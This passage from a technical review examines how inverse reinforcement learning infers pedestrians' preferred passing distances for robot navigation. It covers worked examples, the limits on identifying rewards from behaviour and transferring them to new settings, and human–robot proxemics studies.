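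Moving from 0.5 to 1.0 metre lowers the closeness penalty by 1.30 points and raises the walking penalty by 0.39, so the total falls. Moving on to 1.5 metres lowers the closeness penalty by only 0.65 points and raises the walking penalty by 1.16, so the total rises. A robot that always takes the path with the lowest total penalty would therefore pass at 1 metre every time, although half the people in the recording did something else.

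The same weights can be used to predict how people will move in places that weren't filmed. If a pillar in another corridor lengthens the detour to 0.5 metres for the middle path and 0.8 metres for the widest one, the model predicts that 54% of people would pass at 0.5 metres, 29% at 1.0 and 17% at 1.5. The most common distance falls from 1.0 metres to 0.5 even though the preferences are the same.

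The perfect fit to the first corridor proves very little, however. Two weights can reproduce almost any three shares, so the model would have fitted just as well if the walkers had chosen by rolling dice. A real test needs a fourth distance, or a second corridor like the one with the pillar. (Adding a third feature would make matters worse, because many different sets of weights would then fit equally well.)

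Reporting the weights to two decimal places also overstates their precision. If the shares came from 100 walkers, the 95% margin of error would be about ±1.2 for the closeness weight and ±2.4 for the detour weight, so the true detour weight could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 6.2. With 1,000 walkers, these margins would be about two-thirds smaller.

### One wheelchair driver

Kim and Pineau, whose robotic wheelchair learned from one person's driving, used Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a close relative of maximum-entropy IRL. Their version applies the exponential rule to each step instead of to the whole path. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes, two of which begin with the same turn. A whole-path model gives each route a probability of one third, while a step-by-step model gives one half to the route that branches off alone and one quarter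 to each of the others. The weights from a step-by-step model may therefore partly reflect where routes branch.

Kim and Pineau's program described each cell of floor as high, medium or low on four features: crowding, the speed of the crowd, its direction, and distance to the goal. Direction mattered most. Its weight ran from 1.7 for a cell that somebody was about to enter to −2.3 for one that people were leaving, a range of 4.0, compared with 2.2 for crowding. Speed had zero weight, which may be partly due to a penalty in the program that pushes weak weights to zero.

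None of these features is a distance in metres, so the wheelchair's clearance resulted from the trade-offs among them. Kim and Pineau ran each situation ten times with a human driver, the IRL planner and a standard planner. The table gives the average distance in metres between the centres of the wheelchair and the nearest pedestrian at their closest point.

| Situation | Human driver | IRL planner | Standard planner |
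|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian approaching | 1.64 | 1.62 | 1.16 |
| One pedestrian crossing | 1.49 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| Several pedestrians | 1.00 | 1.13 | 0.86 |
| Busy hallway | 0.97 | 1.06 | 0.73 |

The human driver left about 40% less room in the busy hallway than with a single approaching pedestrian, and the IRL planner adjusted in much the same way. This adjustment is good evidence that a learned cost function can capture how clearance depends on the situation, which a rule with one fixed distance cannot do.

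The learned weights may not fully explain these results. The planner also had a hand-written rule that could stop the wheelchair when an obstacle came within about a metre, which may have increased the last two distances. In the hallway, a person sitting in the wheelchair gave 18% of the commands. The standard planner was also a fairly weak baseline, since Kim and Pineau acknowledge that it has mostly succeeded in places where nothing else moves.

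### Crowds of shoppers and office workers

A weighted sum adds up each feature's effect independently, so it cannot make closeness matter more when the other person is walking fast unless the engineer adds a feature for that combination. Wulfmeier, Ondruska and Posner replaced the weighted sum with a neural network in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015). Training still compares how often the model's walkers and the real ones visit each place, then adjusts the network to shrink the difference. But the result no longer contains a number like 2.17 that an engineer can read.

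Fahad and colleagues trained such a network on recordings from a business centre in Osaka, where 49 sensors had tracked members of the public over 92 days. The network learned from 10 million single steps and predicted the next step correctly 96.6% of the time. People mostly keep walking in the same direction, so this accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, and the team did not report how well a rule of always predicting a straight path would have done.

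Predicting whole paths is a harder test. The team gave the program the start, destination and number of steps for each of 1,500 pedestrians, and the program simulated the path. The simulated positions were 0.40 metres from the real ones on average, over paths averaging 16.3 metres. That is quite accurate for forecasting where someone will be but coarse for learning about personal space, since 0.40 metres is most of the difference between passing someone at 0.5 metres and passing at 1 metre.

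The features also limit what this network could learn about distance. They divide the area around a pedestrian into ten zones, four of them within about 3 metres. For each zone, they record whether anyone is there and roughly how fast and in which direction they are moving. A stranger half a metre ahead and a stranger 2.5 metres ahead can therefore produce identical inputs. The network can learn to steer around people, but even with data from more shoppers, it cannot directly learn to prefer 1 metre of clearance to half a metre.

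### Is it distance or the risk of collision?

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Pedestrian–robot Coordination*, Gonon and Billard (2023) include closeness and a second feature that anticipates collisions, based on how soon two people would bump into each other if neither changed course. The second feature rises steeply as the collision approaches and drops to almost nothing once they are on course to miss each other. Two people can be near each other with no collision ahead, as when they walk side by side, or far apart and heading straight for each other.

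The program learned from less than two minutes of shopping mall footage, split into 22 clips of 4.8 seconds each. Gonon and Billard fitted two models that differ in how they penalise acceleration. After they rescaled the features to make them comparable, anticipated collisions had about 20 times the weight of closeness in one model and 7 times in the other. Kim and Pineau found a similar pattern with their wheelchair, where the direction of the crowd mattered more than its density.

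If this is right, much of what looks like a preferred distance may be a by-product of avoiding collisions. A program that uses only closeness, like the one in the worked example, would attribute the whole effect to the closeness weight and then predict badly for people standing still or walking together. But the result comes from very little footage, and Gonon and Billard's closeness feature fades quickly, from 0.61 at half a metre to 0.14 at 1 metre and 0.01 at 1.5 metres. Their models could hardly have detected a preference for more room than that.

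Both learned models predicted people's positions better than a model that assumes everyone keeps a constant velocity. On recordings from a university campus, they also beat the method of Kretzschmar and colleagues for the first four seconds. The team counted a collision whenever two people's centres came within 0.4 metres. The real campus walkers had two collisions, and the constant-velocity model produced 38. One learned model produced four and the other produced none, fewer than the real walkers had.

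Gonon and Billard then put the second model on a robotic wheelchair in a busy university corridor. It completed four of five trips, and a supervisor stopped the other when the wheelchair tried to pass between two people who were standing too close together, one of whom had not seen it. The planner assumes that everyone will help to avoid a collision, which a distracted person does not do. Pedestrians generally did more than the robot to avoid collisions, and twice someone walking ahead of it moved to get more room. The team did not ask any of the pedestrians how they felt.

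### Learning from imperfect or scarce demonstrations

All these methods assume that the demonstrations show roughly what the robot should do. But an operator steering a robot through a crowd will sometimes get in people's way, and ordinary IRL would learn from those moments too. In *SoLo T-DIRL*, Xu, Chakhachiro and colleagues (2022) therefore rank the demonstrations by how often people near the robot suddenly change speed or direction, divided by the length of the robot's path. Training pushes the network to give higher rewards to the demonstrations that disturbed people less.

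This lets the system learn from bystanders' reactions, which copying the operator would not do. It still measures comfort only indirectly, because people also change speed for other reasons, such as seeing a friend, and someone pinned against a wall may be very uncomfortable without moving.

Xu and colleagues take the robot's comfortable distance from a formula that earlier researchers fitted to the Osaka recordings, not from the operator's demonstrations. In the formula, people accept less room as the crowd gets denser, so the distance falls from 1.53 metres at a density value of 1 to 0.57 metres at 2. The team's robot drove through a corridor at the University of Michigan using distances derived from pedestrians in Japan.

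*Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kathuria, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the shortage of demonstrations with S-MEDIRL, a method that learned from only 15 demonstrations. In these, human experts steered a simulated robot through a narrow doorway while a simulated person came the other way. The team added extra paths from nearby starting points. They also penalised sharp differences in reward between neighbouring patches of floor, because a small patch with a misleadingly high reward can trap the robot.

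The system ran five times in each of 13 new situations and succeeded in about 92% of runs, compared with about 82% without the smoothing. That difference is six or seven runs out of 65, which could be due to chance. The difference from ORCA, a standard collision-avoidance program, is much clearer. When guided only by the shortest route, ORCA got stuck facing the person in ten of the 13 situations. A version of ORCA with a rule for backing off succeeded about as often as the unsmoothed network, but the person took about 20 seconds longer and the robot about 30.

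The robot had learned to wait to one side of the door, a social skill that nobody had written down as a rule. But the simulated person never gave way, so the test could not show whether the robot can negotiate with someone who might. The test also measured success and time, which have little to do with how much room people want.

### Copying actions without inferring a reward

Ziebart and colleagues count IRL as a form of imitation learning because both learn from demonstrations. Roboticists also use "imitation learning" more narrowly for systems that copy actions without inferring a reward, which is the sense used here. Such a system learns only a policy, like the one Nguyen and colleagues trained, that maps each situation directly to an action.

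In the worked example, an imitation learner would copy the observed pattern, passing at 0.5 metres 20% of the time, at 1.0 metres 50% and at 1.5 metres 30%. In the corridor with the pillar, it would have no weights with which to recalculate those percentages. Unless its recordings included something similar, it might still choose 1 metre most often, although most of the people it had learned from would now pass closer.

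Copying has advantages too, since the engineer does not have to choose features or assume that people are minimising a cost. Training is also simpler, because many IRL programs have to solve a new planning problem after every correction. Baghi and Dudek (2021) reduce that computation in *Sample Efficient Social Navigation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by reusing the robot's earlier practice runs.

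They also point out that copying pedestrians is difficult because recordings give their positions but not the actions behind them, and a robot often cannot perform the same actions anyway. For example, most wheelchairs cannot move sideways to let somebody past, as a person on foot can. A reward for leaving room still makes sense for a machine that has to do it by turning early.

However, IRL does not automatically work better in new places. A neural network can give unreliable rewards in situations unlike its training data, just as a policy can choose bad actions there. Kathuria and colleagues found that their robot sometimes got stuck in such situations before they added the smoothing.

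Their system is fairly typical in combining methods. It uses a learned reward to choose the route and ORCA to follow it and avoid collisions, so part of the robot's behaviour at close range comes from a conventional program. Some recent planners, covered in a later section, use language models or take a desired style of movement as an input. Kathuria and colleagues plan to add a vision and language model to rate the quality of each demonstration.

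### Resemblance and comfort

Most of the tests above measure only how closely a robot's movement resembles that of the people in its recordings, which does not establish whether people are comfortable near it.

| Measure | Used by | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prediction of the next step | Fahad and colleagues | Resemblance |
| Distance between predicted and real positions | Fahad and colleagues; Gonon and Billard | Resemblance |
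| Clearance compared with a human driver's | Kim and Pineau | Resemblance |
| Number of collisions | Gonon and Billard | Safety |
| Success and time taken | Kathuria and colleagues | Efficiency |
| Sudden changes of speed or direction nearby | Xu and colleagues (to rank demonstrations) | Disturbance, an indirect sign of discomfort |
| Ratings by the people the robot passes | Jafari and colleagues | Comfort |

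Jafari and colleagues' hallway study, the only one here that asked people directly, did not test an IRL system. Kim and Pineau hypothesise that pedestrians would feel more comfortable with their planner than with the standard one. This is plausible because the standard planner came within 0.75 metres of someone crossing its path, but the ratings in the hallway study depended only weakly on how near the robot came.

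Baghi and Dudek observe that good measures of social navigation are hard to define, and that a robust one could itself serve as the goal of training. This helps to explain why researchers rely on resemblance, which needs only the recordings they already have. Asking people how they felt is slower, but Kim and Pineau could have done it without difficulty in their first situation, where a single pedestrian walked towards the wheelchair ten times for each way of driving it. By asking the pedestrian one question after each run, they could have learned whether 1.62 metres felt better than 1.16.

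## Why does observed distance not settle what people prefer?

A clearance of 1.62 metres has several possible explanations. The pedestrian may like that much space. But the room may have been so wide that leaving a big gap took almost no extra effort, the driver may have done nearly all the steering, or one of them may have misjudged the distance. More footage of the same room would not show which explanation is true, so it would be worth asking people what they prefer.

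### The same preferences in a narrower corridor

A narrower corridor, like the pillar in the worked example, can make the same walkers pass closer to people. Obstacles could also make every detour three times as long while the weights stay at 2.17 on closeness and 3.88 on each metre of detour.

| Passing distance | Detour, wide corridor | Share | Detour, narrow corridor | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
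| 0.5 m | 0 m | 20% | 0 m | 45% |
| 1.0 m | 0.1 m | 50% | 0.3 m | 52% |
| 1.5 m | 0.4 m | 30% | 1.2 m | 3% |

The average clearance falls from 1.05 metres to 0.79 metres. If the two corridors were in different cities, someone who compared only the averages would wrongly report a cultural difference of 26 cm.

IRL can avoid this mistake if the engineer measures the detours. Given the correct lengths, the program finds weights of 2.17 and 3.88 in both corridors. But suppose the engineer combines the narrow corridor's shares with the wide corridor's detours. The program then finds the same closeness weight and a detour weight of 11.6, so these people appear to dislike walking three times as much as they do. Long detours and an ordinary dislike of walking produce exactly the same shares as short detours and a tripled dislike. More video cannot separate the two, though a tape measure can. (A later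 section comes to real corridors, in the *ACME* recordings.)

Crowding has a similar effect, and it also limits how far apart people can be. With two people per square metre, no arrangement can keep everyone more than about 76 cm from their nearest neighbour, measured between centres, so people who want 80 cm and people who want 2 metres will look much the same. The effect is still large at much lower densities. Kim and Pineau's human driver left 67 cm less room in a busy hallway than for a single approaching pedestrian. That difference, from one person on one machine, is slightly larger than the whole range of national averages in the 42-country survey.

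Some of the distance between people in a recording is not a choice. Two people walking along opposite walls may pass 3 metres apart without trying to. Gregorj, Yücel and colleagues (2023), in *Social aspects of collision avoidance*, allow for this by calculating how close a lone walker and an oncoming pair would have come if they had all carried straight on. They then compare that with how close the walkers actually came, and count only the difference as avoidance. The method needs a fairly straight, wide space, because people in a curved or cluttered one also turn to avoid the walls.

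Gregorj and colleagues used trajectories from two sites where coders had watched video of pairs walking together. The coders labelled 816 pairs as couples, colleagues, family or friends, and 859 by how intensely the two were interacting. Avoidance was stronger when the pair had a closer bond or were interacting more, and lone walkers were less likely to cut between them. Average clearance therefore depends on who is out walking. The researchers suggest that a family amusement park may need different crowd management from a trade fair. By the same reasoning, if a robot company recorded one city on a Sunday and another on a Monday, it could wrongly attribute a difference in clearance to culture when the cause was who people were walking with.

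### Two people set the distance

Gregorj and colleagues measure relative avoidance, which cannot be attributed to either side of an encounter alone. People in conversation also set their distance jointly. The classic account is the equilibrium theory that psychologists Michael Argyle and Janet Dean set out in *Eye-Contact, Distance and Affiliation* (1965). In this theory, people feel both drawn to each other and wary of each other, and the two forces balance at a comfortable level of intimacy. Physical closeness, eye contact, smiling and personal topics all add to intimacy, and if one rises too far, people reduce another to compensate. Argyle and Dean had pairs of people talk at 2, 6 and 10 feet, and found less eye contact at the shorter distances.

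The same thing happens in a lift, where people stand shoulder to shoulder and look at the floor. A system that records only positions would not detect the lowered eyes, so it could not distinguish people who are at ease with half a metre from people who are coping with it. However, people sometimes respond to intimacy with more intimacy instead of compensating for it, which is partly why Miles Patterson proposed an alternative model in 1976.

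Even without adjustment of gaze, the person who wants more room may have more influence over the distance. Suppose half the people in a town want 1.2 metres in conversation and half want 0.8, and that stepping back is easier than closing in on someone who is retreating. Every pair will then stand at 1.2 metres unless both want 0.8, which happens a quarter of the time. The average observed distance is 1.1 metres, although people prefer 1 metre on average. On a packed pavement, where nobody can step back, observed distances could instead be shorter than people prefer.

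People may also keep their distance for the other person's sake. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, study this using multi-agent IRL, which infers the rewards of several people who are reacting to one another. For two people, their model is:

my total reward = my own reward + *λ* × your own reward

Here *λ* (lambda) is my altruism. It is 0 if I ignore your welfare, 1 if I value it as much as mine, and negative if I want you to be worse off. Suppose everyone in the worked example dislikes closeness equally and has a *λ* of 0.5. The weight of 2.17 then consists of about 1.45 for the walker's own discomfort and 0.72 for the stranger's. Ordinary IRL would attribute all of it to the walker's own discomfort.

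An observer who watches only one fixed group cannot fully recover people's own rewards, even if the observer already knows how altruistic everyone is. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that if each person is observed in two different groups, and people behave differently enough in the two, the data determine everyone's altruism exactly and everyone's own reward up to a constant. A change in someone's altruism *λ* has different effects with different partners, so no single adjustment to that person's own reward can reproduce those effects in both groups.

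They tested this on simulated players, scaling the errors so that random guessing would score 1. In randomly generated three-player games, their main method estimated altruism with an error of 0.024 using data from several groups and 0.352 using data from one. Another of their methods had an error of 0.059 with a single group, so several groups were not always necessary, but it did worse in four-player games. In a simulated kitchen, they used the inferred rewards to build a helper with adjustable altruism. A rival method failed to separate the two kinds of motive, and increasing its helper's altruism sometimes left the partner worse off. A robot that tries to be considerate using rewards that mix the two motives could have the same problem.

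A busy concourse would provide this variety, because every walker passes many others. Other assumptions fit strangers less well. The model assumes that people know one another's rewards, which Villin and Dimitrakakis consider reasonable for people who know each other. It also assumes that each person is equally altruistic towards everyone, which fits poorly with the evidence that walkers give couples more room than colleagues. The theorem assumes full knowledge of how people behave in each group, but each encounter on a concourse lasts a couple of seconds.

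Preferences are even harder to infer from conventions. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025) point out in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that one Nash equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour, can be consistent with many different sets of rewards. Keeping left in the second city is an equilibrium whether people like the left or only want to match each other.

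Freihaut and Ramponi reduce the ambiguity by assuming some randomness in people's choices, which they say leaves only one equilibrium for any set of rewards. When people choose between left and right, that holds only if their choices are random enough. If matching the other person is worth more than two points under the exponential rule, "mostly left" and "mostly right" are both equilibria. Footage of people on an empty street would be more informative, because someone with no one to avoid would follow the convention only out of habit or taste.

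### Many reward functions fit the same behaviour

Even one person alone in a fully measured corridor leaves some ambiguity. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described the best-known kind, potential shaping, in 1999. Give every situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, and set the potential to zero where the journey ends. Then change the reward for each step from *s* to *s′* as follows:

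new reward = old reward + *γ*Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

*γ* (gamma) is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. On a journey from *s*₀ through *s*₁ and *s*₂ to the end, the additions are *γ*Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀), then *γ*²Φ(*s*₂) − *γ*Φ(*s*₁), then −*γ*²Φ(*s*₂). They sum to −Φ(*s*₀), which is the same for every route from *s*₀, so the ranking of routes and the behaviour stay the same.

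For example, if there is no discounting and the patch of floor beside a stranger has a potential of 3, walkers gain three extra points for stepping onto it and lose three for stepping off. Their behaviour does not change, but an engineer who looked only at the reward for approaching would conclude that people love to stand next to strangers. The worked example avoided this problem because the engineer assumed that rewards depend only on closeness and detour. The recordings provided no evidence for that assumption.

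*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies exactly what several kinds of data cannot determine about a person's preferences, even when the data is unlimited and the learner's model of the person is correct.

| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Choices of someone who takes all the best actions and no others | Any change to the reward that leaves the same actions best |
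| Choices that follow an exponential rule at every step | Potential shaping, and any shift of reward between a step's possible outcomes that keeps its average the same |
| Noisy comparisons of whole paths | Potential shaping with an equal potential at every starting point, and rewards for steps nobody can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of any stretches of path | Only the rewards for impossible steps |

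The second row covers maximum causal entropy IRL. If the data are recorded paths instead of complete knowledge of how the person would choose, they also do not determine the rewards for steps that nobody can reach.

Preference learning fits a reward function to people's comparisons or ratings of options, such as the comparisons in the last two rows. Asking people which of two short clips they would rather experience can, in principle, settle questions that observing their behaviour cannot. The comparisons must be noisy to show how strongly people prefer one clip to the other. If someone always picks the better clip, we learn only the order, but if they pick it 60% of the time, we learn that the two are close. Skalse and colleagues warn that this inference depends heavily on the noise having precisely the assumed form.

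IRL measures each weight relative to the randomness in people's choices, so 2.17 is not an absolute amount of discomfort. If people in another city care about the same things in the same proportions but choose more consistently, both weights will be larger, so their ratio is safer to compare. In the worked example, the ratio is 2.17 / 3.88 = 0.56, so walkers would accept 56 cm of extra walking to remove one full unit of closeness.

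Much of this ambiguity is harmless if the robot only plans routes in the recorded corridor, because the candidate rewards lead to the same best routes there. It matters when someone treats the reward as a description of what people want or uses it in another place.

### Preferences and mistakes

So far, the learner has had a correct model of how people turn preferences into movement. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without one. They use "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including all the person's biases and errors. Their argument has five steps:

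1. Behaviour results from a reward function and a planner together, and an observer sees neither.
2. Watching someone can reveal, at most, everything they would do in every situation. The argument grants the observer all of this from the start, so further watching adds nothing.
3. For any reward function at all, some planner would produce exactly this behaviour. (The proof is a planner that ignores the reward and always does what the person does.) Behaviour therefore rules out no reward function.
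4. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help. If simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program, some absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be. For instance, the person may want nothing and act by rote, or may want precisely to take whatever action they take. And for every sensible explanation, there is one of about the same length in which the person wants the exact opposite and always plans to get the worst result.
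5. The explanation that people would consider reasonable is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which biases a person has, how strong they are and when they apply.

They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that no amount of observation can supply them. Using an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, they show that without these assumptions, whatever a robot does, some reward function would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

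The third step is almost trivially true. The fourth depends on the programming language, because a contrived language could make any explanation the shortest, so Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages. They offer the last step only as a conjecture, supported by the many known biases and by thousands of years of failure to find a simple theory of human rationality.

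The same observed distance can have more than one plausible explanation. People who pass at half a metre may be content with it, or they may want 70 cm and judge distances badly. Givon-Benjio and colleagues found that perceived distance shifted after the COVID-19 outbreak, which makes the second explanation a realistic possibility. A robot should copy the distance if people are content with it, and probably leave more room if they are misjudging it.

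Armstrong and Mindermann say their result is "no reason for despair". They hope a few minimal assumptions about planners and rewards will let us infer the rest from data. People do something like this all the time, and often agree about what a third person wants, so they must already share some assumptions.

Other kinds of data also help, although the argument still partly applies to them. An answer to a questionnaire is also behaviour, and a sufficiently perverse planner could produce any answer. But the assumption that people usually say "stop" when they feel uncomfortable is much weaker than the assumption that they walk optimally. An experimenter could also test the misjudgement explanation by marking distances on the floor and seeing whether people who had passed at half a metre now kept further away. This test would still assume that an informed choice is a better guide to preference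 than an uninformed one, but few people would object to that.

Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Miller in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. If views about what counts as a mistake vary between cultures, an engineer who decides which of another city's habits are mistakes may be applying their own city's norms.

Most systems use a simple rule, such as the exponential one, and accept that it is slightly wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate worked out how far behaviour can depart from the assumed rule before the error in the inferred reward exceeds a given limit. They concluded that even very small departures can cause very large errors.

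In the worked example, this could happen if 10 of every 100 walkers were looking at their phones and would have gone straight past at half a metre whatever they preferred. The attentive walkers then split 10, 50 and 30 between the three distances, which gives a closeness weight of 3.56 and a detour weight of 5.26. A program that doesn't account for the phones fits its weights to the combined split of 20, 50 and 30, and gets 2.17 and 3.88. It underestimates how much people mind closeness by almost 40%. Observing a million walkers would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

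This is also a reason to be cautious about the margins of error in the previous section. They account for the uncertainty from observing a small number of walkers, but they assume that the exponential rule is true, so they don't include any error from using the wrong model.

### Using a recovered reward in a different setting

Even if the model of behaviour is about right, a recovered reward may not carry over to a new setting. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) study when such a reward remains useful after a change in the dynamics, the rules that determine what each action leads to. For a pedestrian, a new pillar or a slippery floor changes the dynamics. Whether shaping a reward leaves behaviour unchanged depends on the dynamics, so an error in the reward that had no effect on behaviour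 in the old corridor can affect it in the new one.

Earlier work had shown that observing experts with the same reward under two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can remove the ambiguity, given perfect knowledge of their behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that this condition is too weak when the recordings are finite. In their example, a person wants to be in one of two rooms. The person's actions have no effect on which room they end up in under the first set of dynamics, and one action has a slight effect under the second. A reward with the sign reversed, which implies that the person wants the other room, fits their behaviour perfectly under the first set and almost perfectly under the second. A robot that used this reward where actions do matter would perform very badly. A packed station platform comes close to the first set of dynamics, since no step gets anyone more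 room.

Instead of a yes-or-no test, they measure how different two sets of dynamics are by an angle *θ*, which is zero when the second set does nothing to resolve the ambiguity left by the first. Their guarantee for experts observed under two sets is:

loss in any new setting ≤ fitting error / (*k* sin²(*θ*/2))

Here *k* is a constant that depends on the problem. Reducing the angle from 60 degrees to 6 makes the guarantee about 90 times weaker. Recordings from two nearly identical corridors therefore add little to recordings from one, whereas the wide and narrow corridors above would make a useful pair. A reward learned from only one setting is guaranteed to transfer only to similar settings. These are worst-case guarantees, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large, so a reward may transfer much better than the formula guarantees.

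Skalse and colleagues prove a more negative result, that a reward can fit the original setting perfectly and still take any values, on average, for the actions whose outcomes have changed. The two papers don't contradict each other, because Skalse and colleagues let the reward for a step depend on where the step ends, while Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour let it depend only on the situation and the action. An engineer who can justify the narrower kind of reward gets much better guarantees.

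If variety matters this much, it makes sense to choose where to record. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for picking the setting that is expected to be most informative. In simulated mazes, a version of it did as well with 20 demonstrations as a method that took the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose unsolvable mazes. An expert who cannot reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that all the other squares are equally attractive.

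The tests also suggest that an inferred reward does not automatically transfer better than copied behaviour. Villin and colleagues tried each method on 1,000 new sets of dynamics and recorded its worst result. When the training settings differed from one another in uneven ways, IRL from one setting had a loss of 24.4, compared with 20.0 for copying the expert and 12.6 for their active method. The advantage of IRL came from seeing people in several settings, but most of the navigation systems in the previous section learned from only one or two.

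More demonstrations reduce only part of the loss. The rest comes from aspects of the reward that did not affect behaviour in any recorded setting, and only a different choice of settings can reduce it. These tests used small artificial worlds and experts who followed the assumed rule exactly, so the reward is likely to be harder to infer from pedestrians.

### Why a new population is a different problem

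Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour open by asking whether a reward learned from one car in one city could train another car in another city. Their theorems cover differences between cars and between roads. Like Villin and colleagues, they assume all the experts share one true reward, and "transfer" in both papers means scoring well on that reward in a new place.

A new population may not share the first population's preferences about distance. If people in a second city mind closeness half as much, recordings from the first city can't show this, however many corridors they cover. Treating the two cities as two experts in different settings doesn't solve the problem, because the method would fit one reward to both cities. A later section covers the results of fitting such mixtures.

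Other people are also part of a walker's setting. Whether an oncoming stranger steps aside affects what each of the walker's actions leads to, much as a pillar does. Moving to a new population therefore changes these dynamics, and possibly the rewards and the planners, together. *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that rewards learned naively from several interacting players can produce undesirable behaviour when the other players change. The transfer theorems might cover the change in how strangers react, if somebody measured it, but they do not cover a change in what people want.

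To tell whether a difference in distance comes from the people or the setting, researchers would have to record different people in the same setting and the same people in different settings. Suppose the second city's walkers split 45, 52 and 3% between the three distances. The first city's walkers would split the same way in a corridor where leaving a metre of room adds 30 cm to the walk and leaving 1.5 metres adds 1.2 metres. If the second city's walkers split this way where those distances added only 10 and 40 cm, the corridor could not explain it. The researchers would then have to find out whether these people really mind detours three times as much or were just in a hurry.

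## Do the distances people keep from each other hold for robots?

A robot that learns its clearance from recordings of pedestrians learns the distance people keep from each other. Before designers used IRL, they copied such distances by hand. *Embodied interaction for service robots*, an early paper on how a robot should pass people, describes zones like Hall's and adds that people in Saudi Arabia and Japan keep much smaller distances than people in the United States and the Netherlands. The 42-country survey contradicts this for Saudi Arabia. But even correct figures for people are useful only if people treat a robot roughly as they treat a stranger.

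People might keep the same distance from robots as from each other. Or the distance might differ while the pattern stays the same, so that people want more room from a tall robot than from a short one, as they do with people. Joosse, Lohse and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Making Appearances* that the same unconscious rules may apply to robots, but with different distances. If so, an engineer could learn the pattern from pedestrians and rescale the distances after testing the robot on a few people. Rescaling won't be enough if the pattern differs too.

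### How close people let a robot come

Joosse and colleagues review several earlier experiments. Walters and colleagues asked people to walk up to a PeopleBot, a wheeled research robot. About 60% stopped between 0.45 and 3.6 metres away, which covers Hall's personal and social zones. The other 40% went closer, into the intimate zone. Walters and colleagues thought these people might not have seen the robot as a social being. Hüttenrauch and colleagues used the same kind of robot in a more interactive task, and nearly everyone stood in the personal zone. Torta and colleagues had a small humanoid robot approach older people, who stopped it at 1.6 to 1.8 metres.

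These results differ by more than a metre, but the robots, the tasks and the participants' ages also differed, so it is hard to say what caused the difference. If Walters and colleagues are right that some people see a robot as a social being and others see it as an object, the average distance across everyone might suit neither group.

Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) collected data for a meta-analysis called *How much distance do humans keep towards robots?* They had to get some of the data by email and estimated some from the figures and text of the original articles, so the pooled data are less exact than if every study had published its measurements.

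### Height, gaze, experience and speed

A robot's height seems to affect the distance people keep from it much as a person's height does. Rajamohan, Scully-Allison and colleagues, in *Factors Influencing The Human Preferred Interaction Distance*, tested 40 students in Nevada with a 58 cm Nao robot and with a PR2 set to 133 cm and then to 164.5 cm. The students kept farther from taller robots. The Nao and the PR2 differ in many ways besides height, so comparing the PR2's two settings isolates the effect of height better.

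Women kept farther from the robots than men did, by 31% in the social zone and 19% in the personal zone. The gap was clearest with the tallest robot, which was about 7 cm taller than the average woman in the study and 15 cm shorter than the average man. Rajamohan and colleagues suggest that people respond to a robot's height relative to their own. If so, having each robot keep the same distance from everyone would suit short people less well than tall people.

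The experiment is weaker evidence about the distances themselves. The experimenters explained Hall's four zones to the students and then asked them to stop at the edge of each one. The students were applying a scheme they had just learned, so the results can't show whether those zones exist for robots. Students also let the robot come up to 3.4 cm closer to them than they went to it. The robot moved at 0.1 metres per second, so an operator who took a third of a second to stop it could have produced the whole difference.

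Gaze fits the human pattern less well. Argyle and Dean's theory implies that people should keep more distance from a robot that looks at them. Takayama and Pantofaru (2009), in *Influences on proxemic behaviors in human-robot interaction*, tested 30 people with a robot whose head pointed at either their face or their legs. When it faced them, women wanted more distance and men wanted less. Joosse and colleagues summarise this as an increase in distance, which leaves out the men. The difference between the sexes needs to be replicated because the sample was so small. In an experiment with the humanoid robot Wakamaru, people who disliked the robot kept farther away when it looked at them more, but people who liked it did not.

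Takayama and Pantofaru also found that people who had experience with pets or robots needed less room around a robot. Agreeable people went closer to it, while people who were more neurotic or had negative attitudes towards robots wanted it to stay farther away. If people get used to robots, a comfortable distance measured before a robot arrives in a city may be out of date after a year of deliveries. However, the study compared different people, and those who choose to work with robots may have been more at ease with them from the start.

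Copying pedestrians' speed looks like a mistake when a robot approaches someone. People walk at about 1.34 metres per second. In the work that Joosse and colleagues review, Butler and Agah found that people preferred a robot to approach at 0.25 or 0.4 metres per second rather than 1.0. Dautenhahn and colleagues used a robot that slowed from 0.4 to 0.25 metres per second as it came near, and 60% of participants found the final speed about right while the rest found it too slow. The preferred speeds are less than a third of walking pace, but they apply to robots approaching someone. A robot moving that slowly along a busy pavement would get in people's way.

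### Passing in front and passing behind

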